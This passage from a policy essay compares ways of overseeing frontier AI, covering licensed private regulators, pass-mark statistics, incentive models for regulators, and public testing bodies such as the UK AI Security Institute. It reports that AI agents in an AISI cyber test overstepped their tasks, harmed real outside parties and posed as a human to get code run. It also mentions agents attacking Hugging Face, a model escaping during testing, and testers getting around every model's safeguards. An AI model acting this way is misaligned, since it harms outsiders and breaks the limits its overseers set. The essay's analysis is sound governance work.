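The proposals differ most clearly on licensing. Hadfield and Freedman say only government can grant and withdraw a licence, because this power makes private oversight legitimate. Kalkar and colleagues say the body that approves evaluators need not be part of government. They cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering and computing degrees, and suggest that independence could protect such a body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. They want to avoid problems like OSHA's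 licensing backlog.

These positions are easier to reconcile if a licence is separated into an expert finding and its legal effect. A nonprofit could check whether a firm is competent to test Heron, while a statute or regulator decides that only approved firms' results count. The nonprofit could then hire better-paid specialists, and a body that answers to the public could still end the arrangement.

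The fuller separation that Kalkar and colleagues propose reduces conflicts of interest, but many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet, and a warning about Heron might have to pass through several of them before anybody acts. That may be acceptable for a dispute over a medical summary, but when a model is helping someone attack a power grid, one authority must be able to suspend it first and settle the disagreements later.

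### Can a pass mark be purely technical?

Most of these proposals depend on separating technical questions from political ones. Freedman argues that independent evaluators could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl calls this fanciful and points out that vaccines have become a political issue even though they are safe.

The choice of a pass mark is a useful test of this claim. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Dangerous models score 70 on average in a virology exam and safe models score 50, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A model fails if it scores above the pass mark, because a high score means it knows more about making a weapon.

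| Threshold | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail | Best choice if passing one dangerous model does as much harm as failing this many safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6.7% | 30.9% | About 24 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 9 |
| 65 | 30.9% | 6.7% | About 3 |

The last column follows from the odds at the threshold. Dangerous and safe models are equally likely to score exactly 60, but there are nine safe models for every dangerous one, so a model with that score has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. Failing that model is worthwhile if passing a dangerous model would do more than nine times as much harm as failing a safe one. At a score of 55, the odds are about 24 to 1 that the model is safe.

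Up to this point, the separation works well. Technical staff can produce the table, and a legislature or regulator can choose the row.

But the table already contains some political choices. To work out what scores dangerous models get, somebody must first decide which models count as dangerous, and therefore how much help to a novice is too much. The rules for running the test can also involve political choices. If METR's figure for Sol had determined whether the model needed extra safeguards, the apparently technical decision about how to count cheating would have settled a political question.

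Political choices can also pass to evaluators through vague laws. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe the trade-offs in AI regulation as "deeply value-laden" and want governments to set the required outcomes. But they would let governments state an outcome as a general principle, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" in self-driving cars. If the government doesn't define "reasonably low", the private regulator has to make a choice that Hadfield and Clark want governments to make.

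A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows where separating the two kinds of question can still help. Citing national security, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to the model days after its launch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by another member of Fathom, reports that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same.

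An evaluator with access to the evidence could have tested whether the technique worked and whether rival models could match it. The public would have learned much more about the order from those findings, although they wouldn't have settled whether the remaining danger justified it. Scholl's vaccine example shows that politicians and the public may reject even good evidence, but they have even less basis for judgment when the evidence is secret.

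Governments can limit political influence on technical work by choosing the threshold and the main counting rules before anyone tests the model. Once people know that Heron scored 58, an argument over whether the threshold should be 55 or 60 is also an argument over whether its developer may sell it.

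## How would a licensed market of private regulators work?

Once a government has chosen its threshold, someone must check that developers stay within it. In a regulatory market, developers must buy this oversight from competing private regulators that the government licenses. Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark first proposed such a market for AI in a December 2019 preprint and published a fuller version in a law journal in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to buy this oversight.

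### Two gaps in ordinary regulation

Western AI laws contain little precise technical detail. They may require a system to be fair or robust without specifying what engineers should measure, and legislators can't fill in the detail quickly enough. Hadfield and Clark call this the technical deficit. By contrast, under Canada's toy safety rules, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees to a flame, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

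Governments have mostly hoped that standards bodies would supply the detail. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set its own objectives, assess its system's effects and keep records, but leaves the company to decide what counts as fair enough.

Standards bodies also create what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. Most of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will use them. This mattered little when engineers wrote rules for steam boilers, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions on riverboats. But how much danger to accept in return for a more useful AI system is a political question, and a private committee doesn't answer to voters. The public also can't easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had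 produced by summer 2022, and the licence forbade them to share copies.

Their proposal divides the work to deal with both problems. The government chooses the outcome, so the political choice stays public, and private regulators compete to find ways of reaching that outcome.

### Buying a regulator

Suppose two private companies, Alder and Birch, hold licences to regulate frontier AI. The law requires the developer of Heron, a frontier model, to sign a contract with one of them. The contract and the government's authorisation let that company write rules for the developer, monitor it and fine it. It would have much more power than today's evaluators, which can only test a model and report what they find.

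A private regulator could also build technology to do some of this work. A regulator of self-driving cars might demand the data the cars produce, use machine learning to spot risky behaviour, and alter the cars' software. Hadfield and Clark want investors to fund such tools because they doubt government would take the financial risks needed to develop them.

If Alder is slow or expensive, the developer can switch to Birch. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be fairly easy, and they suggest governments might limit each regulator's market share so that none dominates.

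The government examines private regulators before it licenses them and audits them afterwards. For example, officials might try to break into the software of facial-recognition drones to see whether a regulator's procedures keep intruders out. If a regulator fails such a test, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

### Can regulators compete on price but not on safety?

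In this design, developers compare private regulators on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark claim that the regulators don't compete on how well they achieve public goals, because each must achieve the outcome the government requires to keep its licence. If that's right, one regulator can undercut another only by finding a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

A licensed market works only if the government can notice when a regulator falls short. It could do this for self-driving cars. Suppose the limit is two accidents a year per 1,000 cars, and two regulators, Alder and Birch, each oversee a million cars. At the limit, each fleet would have about 2,000 accidents, and chance would typically move the total by only about 45. If Birch's fleet has 2,200, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. Officials would have reason to investigate, though they would still have to check whether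 Birch's clients drive in busier cities. But for the worst dangers of frontier AI, both regulators could report zero disasters for years even if one were careless.

The required outcome must also include everything the public cares about. If the government measures only accidents, a private regulator can save money by ignoring traffic jams.

The government must also be able to carry out its threat to revoke a licence. If Birch loses its licence, its clients need another regulator immediately. OSHA's experience with UL shows how hard it is to discipline a firm that nobody can replace. Hadfield and Clark concede that a field with only two or three developers may not support several private regulators. Even with six frontier developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income.

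The small number of developers also weakens one argument for the market. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. With six frontier developers, it would be watching about as many regulators as there are developers.

Finally, officials must be willing to pay for oversight and act on its findings. Hadfield and Clark cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't make up for a lack of political will. They also worry that legislators might overreact to an accident by dictating methods. If developers expected this, they might doubt the private regulators' power and cooperate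 with them less.

### Red-teaming Heron for biological weapons risk

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Hadfield and Clark use it to show how a market could start while the science is still immature. In their example, the policy goal is to reduce the risk that people use frontier models to make biological weapons.

The government would begin by announcing when it expects to license red-teaming firms and the date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. The rule would apply whether developers release their models for anyone to download or keep them private. Investors and donors would then know early that red-teaming firms will have customers. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofits that already do this work either to attract much larger donations or to become companies and raise capital.

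Next, the government would appoint an expert group to assess the firms. A firm's work would have to justify "high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to the best known ways of getting it to help non-state groups produce listed toxins. The group would start with this general principle because researchers are still working out how models might help an attacker and how to detect it, so no numerical limit would be reliable yet.

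The expert group would decide what "high confidence" means. It would advise firms before they applied, rule on the first applications, and then re-examine the licensed firms, probably often at first. As it learned more, it could add detailed requirements or numerical limits.

Alder might apply with a team of biologists who try to talk Heron into helping, plus software that searches for strings of apparently meaningless characters that get past Heron's refusals. Birch might offer only the software, at a lower price. If the group licenses both, the developer can choose the cheaper one.

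How the group interprets "high confidence" would therefore have a large effect on cost. If a firm makes 300 independent attempts to get past Heron's safeguards and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. To lower that figure to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 failures in a row. If the group accepts 300, a firm that makes 3,000 attempts pays for 2,700 that its licence does not require. Neither result is strong evidence about kinds of attack that nobody tried.

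In this example, unelected experts would choose between 1% and 0.1%, which is a decision about acceptable risk. That partly recreates the democratic deficit. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting the tolerable success rate itself and leaving the experts to judge whether a firm's methods can measure it.

The government in this example also can't observe whether Heron makes an attack more likely, which is the outcome it cares about, so the expert group has to judge methods instead. Whether Alder and Birch compete on safety depends on how well the group can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

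### Joining in return for legal protection

Some supporters of private oversight would make it voluntary and reward developers for taking part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury) when a customer's misuse of their models causes the injury. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

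Ball compares AI to the telephone. If a fraudster uses the phone to cheat thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Courts ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and Ball thinks this question has no clear limit when the product is intelligence. He adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money courts award in such cases.

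Ball would not protect developers from all liability. He thinks a developer should probably be liable if a model escapes during testing and starts defrauding people, because no customer misused the model. By the same reasoning, the protection would not have covered OpenAI for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Ball would apply the rules to the whole company instead of to each model, since developers update their models almost weekly.

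Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman heads and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, promotes a similar plan based on independent verification organizations (IVOs). In the version Hadfield and Freedman describe, several licensed IVOs compete to verify each kind of safety claim, using tests they design and run. Verification would help a developer defend itself against a lawsuit. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, for example, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Insurers might also charge verified developers less, and large customers might insist on verification before they buy.

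| | Regulatory market | Private governance | IVO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What does it gain? | Compliance with the law | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A stronger defence in court, and perhaps cheaper insurance and more customers |
| What can the private body do? | Write rules, monitor and fine | Certify or refuse | Verify or refuse |

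An independent verification organization (IVO) is much weaker than a private regulator. Scholl points out that under Fathom's plan, the only serious penalty an IVO can impose would cut off its own income.

A voluntary system also limits how much safety a government can demand. Suppose Heron's developer expects to pay $20 million a year over misuse by customers. Alder charges $2 million and requires safety work that costs $13 million. If joining Alder removed all the expected payments, the developer would spend $15 million to save $20 million, so it would be worth joining. If joining only gave the developer a legal presumption that halved those payments, it would save $10 million and the developer would stay out. It would join Birch if Birch offered the same presumption for $2 million plus $5 million of safety work. If joining were compulsory, the developer could not stay out, but it would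 still have a reason to prefer Birch.

The kind of protection also affects what a developer does after it joins. Under full protection, victims of misuse can't sue even if the developer could easily have done more than the standard required. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care leaves it some reason to do more, because a court might still find that it was careless. Neither reward is well suited to the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. The risk of a disaster that would cost many times that amount therefore adds little to the value of legal protection.

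### Paying regulators to stay alert

A regulatory market can also fail because of how the government pays the private regulators. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others.

In one model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster and saves money, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Before the race, a private regulator chooses to be careful or careless. A careful regulator pays for good detection tools. Companies see this choice and follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a careful regulator. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, it makes the company slow down.

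The main example uses the following values.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of an unsafe company compared with a safe one | 1.5 times |
| Chance of disaster for an unsafe company | 60% |
| Chance that a careful regulator catches an unsafe company | 60% |
| Chance that a careless regulator does | 0 |
| Speed of a caught company compared with a safe one | Half |
| Extra cost of being a careful regulator | 1 unit |
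| Government payment to the regulator for each company | 1.2 units |
| Number of regulators and of companies | 50 of each |

Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying the regulator. Under a bounty, the regulator gets the 1.2 units only when it catches an unsafe company. Under what they call vigilant incentives, it gets the money by default and has to return it if it lets an unsafe company through. The regulator's average profit then depends on what the companies do.

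| Companies' strategy | Careful, bounty | Careless, bounty | Careful, vigilant | Careless, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful regulator frightens the companies in the last row into behaving safely. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses its investment. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since the regulator would still never collect it. Over time, regulators learn to be careless and companies go back to being unsafe.

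Vigilant incentives pay the careful regulator for this deterrence. It keeps its payment of 1.2 units and spends 1, making a profit of 0.2, while the careless regulator must return its payment. In general, the payment must exceed the extra cost of being careful divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. With *p* at zero, any payment above 1 unit is enough. If a careless regulator caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33 units.

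Vigilant incentives don't keep every regulator careful. If all companies are safe whatever happens (first row), a careless regulator earns 1.2 units and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become complacent and unsafe companies can return. If companies are unsafe whatever happens (second row), a careful regulator loses money because it keeps the payment only if it catches both companies in a race, which has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6). The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units for a careful regulator to make a profit.

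Bova and colleagues see an advantage in regulators giving up when they can't deter anyone. In their model, society sometimes gains more from faster progress than it loses from accidents, and strict regulation then does harm. They found that a government regulator with the same detection rate stopped more of the unsafe behaviour that society wanted to prevent, but also slowed companies in many cases where the risk was worth taking.

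That comparison depends heavily on who is harmed by a disaster. In the basic model, only the company that caused it is harmed. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, excessive regulation became much less of a concern and larger payments were easier to justify. This version is more relevant to frontier AI, because outsiders would bear most of the harm if Heron helped somebody make a biological weapon.

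The model's most important assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it found out only 10% of the time, a careless regulator would keep 90% of its payments on average, and the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1 to make care worthwhile. At 1%, the payment would have to exceed 100 units. Vigilant incentives therefore work only if the government does a lot of checking of its own, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

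The model also leaves out evaluator shopping. It matches companies to regulators, but in practice Heron's developer could choose Birch because Birch is careless. It leaves out capture too, although Bova and colleagues warn that the rewards a developer offers a regulator for approval might outweigh anything the government offers. Finally, the model assumes that companies learn by copying their peers, while a handful of large developers would probably plan ahead more.

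The result about bounties still matters for today's evaluators because, as Bova and colleagues point out, a reputation for catching unsafe companies can work like a bounty if it brings in future work. An evaluator whose donors reward alarming findings might struggle to raise money once its scrutiny had made developers more careful, or might be tempted to exaggerate.

### Would speed and cost win?

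Scholl argues that licensed evaluators would do the minimum the government required and compete for clients on speed and cost, because "Anything else is bad business." Hadfield and Clark could accept much of this description. In their design, the government sets the minimum and competition makes it cheaper to meet. Where officials can measure the result, as with car accidents, the public gets the safety it asked for at a lower price. Scholl's objection is much more serious where officials can't measure the result, because evaluators can then save time and money by falling below the minimum.

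The two sides draw different lessons from credit ratings. Scholl stresses that the rating agencies had government certification and still inflated their ratings, because the penalties came late and never threatened their survival. Hadfield and Clark blame the lack of formal government oversight, along with rules that shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, and together they suggest that a licence does little good unless somebody checks the holder's work and can impose serious penalties.

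Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to help with this checking by watching each other. If one regulator, Birch, cuts corners, its rival Alder loses clients and so has a reason to report it. But Alder would need to see Birch's tests to know what Birch had skipped, and Birch's contracts with developers might keep those tests secret. The government could require regulators to share their methods with rivals as a condition of the licence.

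Hadfield and Freedman would let the government revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, even if no disaster had occurred. They also expect insurers and customers to create demand for verification. This demand would probably be weaker for the risk of a biological attack, as with hospitals that buy Heron, especially if insurance policies excluded such attacks.

These replies all depend on a capable government, which supporters of the idea don't take for granted. In April 2024, 33 experts met in Toronto to work out how to implement regulatory markets. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they concluded that governments still needed clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise, and systems for licensing and insurance, and they recommended pilot projects. The institute, which Hadfield used to direct, cites an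 outside evaluation of a customer service tool at the Canadian company TELUS as a sign of progress. But testing a customer service tool is much easier than judging whether Heron could help with a weapon.

The obvious cure for evaluator shopping is for a public body to assign evaluators to developers at random, as reformers proposed for credit ratings. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Random assignment would certainly stop an evaluator from winning clients with a better test, but it would also stop Birch from winning them through leniency. The public body could still reward good tests by giving more assignments to evaluators that found faults it had planted.

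## What would a single testing body do better, and where would it fall short?

A government might prefer to give all testing to one body rather than license private evaluators, assign them to developers and plant faults to catch the careless ones. If Heron failed that body's tests, its developer would have no other evaluator to try, so evaluator shopping would end without any disclosure rules.

A single testing body could be a government institute that tests models by agreement with developers, an agency that must approve models before release, or an industry body under public supervision. Whether a tester is public is a separate question from whether it is the only one. The UK's testing institute is public, but it is one of several evaluators of frontier models. The US nuclear industry has a single private inspectorate of its own.

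### Institutes that test by agreement

The UK founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, at least twice as many people as METR has now. It works with the government's defence scientists and cybersecurity officials, so it can draw on knowledge about weapons and attacks that a private evaluator might never get.

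AISI can't demand access to models. Developers grant it access before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It also can't approve or ban models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems* reports that it passes its findings to developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards.

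An evaluation from the summer of 2026 shows what this arrangement can achieve. AISI tested the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents running on non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express reports that some agents went beyond their assigned tasks and took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent posed as a human online to get permission to run malicious code on a live website. The attempt failed, and researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

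AISI published an account of the incident, but its findings had no legal effect on the release of either model. If it had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to sell, it could have said so but not stopped the sale. The incident also shows that a public tester can endanger outsiders much as a private one can, since the website was a real one outside the test.

AISI's access soon proved fragile. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). By October 12 AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government had spent several weeks negotiating to keep this access (The Tribune,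 *Build machines that serve us*). A foreign institute's access can therefore depend as much on the developer's government as on the developer.

The US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Officials could therefore compare Heron's advice with classified research on what usually stops people from making a weapon, without telling the developer which answers worried them.

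Some of the tests the centre might use come from outside developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale published through a partnership with the centre.

### An agency that can say no

The European Union has given its AI Office much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through this office. The Commission can demand documents, require access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

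But the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval. They must assess the risks of their most capable models and notify the Commission, and can then release them. The enforcement powers were only four months old at the start of December, too short a time to judge how firmly the office will use them.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, told CBS News in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that he wants the US government to test models before release and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". He and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, do the testing. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications,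 along with information about training, safety tests and release plans.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. An executive order that President Trump signed in June provides only for voluntary access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

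Pre-release approval has had some support in Congress for years. A failed bill, summarised in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and banned the release of risky models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a similar power in September. Gottheimer's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is still unclear how the party will approach AI.

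### Sixty days and thalidomide

Gottheimer's bill would let the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. Under a 1938 US law, a company could likewise sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress abolished automatic permission in 1962.

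When an agency has too few staff to review every model, the default rule determines what happens to the rest. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, so the NSA receives 30 a year but can review only 20. If a model is approved when the agency doesn't respond, ten a year are released without a full review, whereas if it is refused, the queue grows by ten a year.

Even a well-staffed agency has to balance the risk of approving dangerous models against the risk of delaying safe ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a one-month review catches six of them while a two-month review catches eight. Giving every model the second month would stop two more dangerous models but delay 90 safe ones by a month, which is 45 months of delay for each additional dangerous model stopped. If the agency extended only the 20 most doubtful reviews, and these included the two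 dangerous models that the longer review catches, the delay would fall to at most nine months for each. An optional extension, as in Gottheimer's bill, therefore makes more sense than a longer review for every model.

The amount of error an agency tolerates should depend on what people lose by waiting. Researchers traditionally design drug trials so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated that the best figure would be about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly, and below 2% for prostate cancer. An agency could similarly demand strong evidence before approving a version of Heron that can run laboratory equipment, and much weaker evidence for a small update to the version already on sale.

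Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers near a deadline may accept evidence they would have questioned earlier.

Critics of the FDA have long argued that it errs towards delay, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the patients who died waiting for a good one. With frontier AI, a testing body may well be pushed towards approving too soon instead. Heron's developer knows what a month of delay costs and can lobby against it, whereas the future victims of a biological attack don't know who they are and so can't lobby for caution.

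Delay would be hardest on small developers. The partisan opinion newsletter *amuse on X* argues that an order to stop development can ruin a small company before an appeal ends, because its investors leave and its engineers take other jobs. The point is sound, and it is a good reason for any approval agency to explain its decisions in writing and offer a fast appeal.

### What makes members of an industry body obey?

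The US nuclear industry created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the assembled chief executives, according to Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies cooperated mainly because another serious accident at any plant could threaten them all, which is what Rees's title refers to.

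This pressure wasn't always enough. INPO, a private body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It wrote to the owner's board to condemn the company's management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

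Frontier AI developers would find it harder to copy INPO's practice of inspecting members with engineers borrowed from other members. Most US electricity companies had local monopolies in 1979, so one could lend engineers to another without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would learn valuable secrets. An AI testing body would therefore need its own permanent inspectors. With only about six members, it would also depend heavily on each member's fees.

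The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerage firms, relies on law instead. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. An expelled firm can't carry on in that business, whereas Heron's developer could carry on today without a certificate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with similar powers might also need government approval for its harshest penalty.

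FINRA was the main supervisor of its industry, yet it failed to act on credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud. A 2009 review for its board found that it had received such warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. It failed to act partly because staff doubted whether the products he sold fell within its authority. An AI body could make a similar mistake if its authority covered models on sale but not those a developer used only internally.

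### Public, or the only one?

The cases above make it possible to separate the advantages of public authority from those of having just one tester.

| Advantage | Where it comes from | Could several evaluators have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand access and stop a release | Public authority | They could have a legal right of access, but a regulator or court would have to stop the release |
| Use of classified research | Mostly from being public | Yes, if government clears their staff |
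| No need for developers' fees | Public funding | Yes, with grants |
| No evaluator shopping | Being the only body | Yes, if someone assigns them or all results must be disclosed |
| Comparable results | Being the only body | Partly, with common reporting rules |
| One costly trial instead of three | Being the only body | Yes, if they share the data |
| A view of the same fault in several developers' models | Being the only body | Yes, if they report faults to a shared database |

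AISI demonstrates the last advantage to some extent, though it isn't the only evaluator. In December 2025 it drew on two years of tests to compare models from different companies and generations, which an evaluator that had tested only one developer's models couldn't have done. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations, but that they still found some way around the safeguards of every system.

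Several evaluators could therefore have most of the benefits of a single body. A single body's main weakness is that no other evaluator can notice its mistakes or, as with UL, take over its work if the government suspends it.

### Money, staff and political direction

A public tester doesn't need developers' fees, but it depends on politicians for its budget. The US centre receives $10 million a year. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, all of it would pay for between 17 and 33 of the most limited audits, or continuous high-assurance audits of perhaps two or three developers. A House bill would provide $20 million, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government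 struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector.

Gottheimer says private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has plenty of people with clearances, and its expertise suits tests of hacking. It seems less suited to judging whether Heron could help a novice grow a pathogen, so it would probably have to borrow biologists.

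Political direction is the other danger. The US centre hired a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. According to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), officials had also asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

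Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but outsiders can't check if a public tester doesn't publish. METR can at least complain publicly if Anthropic removes something from a report, while civil servants usually can't complain publicly about their own government. The US centre is also easy to reshape because Congress has never authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. A statute could give the centre a fixed-term director and require it to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details.

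### Borrowing Boeing's engineers

An agency that is short of experts can use experts employed by the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the only body that can certify a new American airliner, but the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system while Boeing paid their salaries, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

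The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

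The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result but didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

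The committee also found that the FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over whether debris from an engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. So more staff would have solved only part of the problem. Being a public body didn't protect the FAA's judgement from Boeing's influence, and US airlines had no second certifier to consult. China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

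Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Among other changes, the FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees.

An agency that reviewed Heron would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because the people who understand the model best work for its developer. They could reasonably run routine tests and explain the results. But if one of them discovered that Heron could do something dangerous, the agency would rely on that person to report it against the wishes of an employer that could end their career. OpenAI's dismissal of its main technical contact for METR, whatever the reason, could make employees less willing to take that risk.

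## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Boeing paid the engineers who checked its aircraft for the FAA. A developer that hires an outside evaluator has even more influence, because the developer-pays model combines three decisions: who pays, who selects the evaluator and who sets the fee. A law can separate these decisions. New York limits the fee for vehicle emissions tests, but drivers still pay it and choose the garage, and garages still compete by being lenient.

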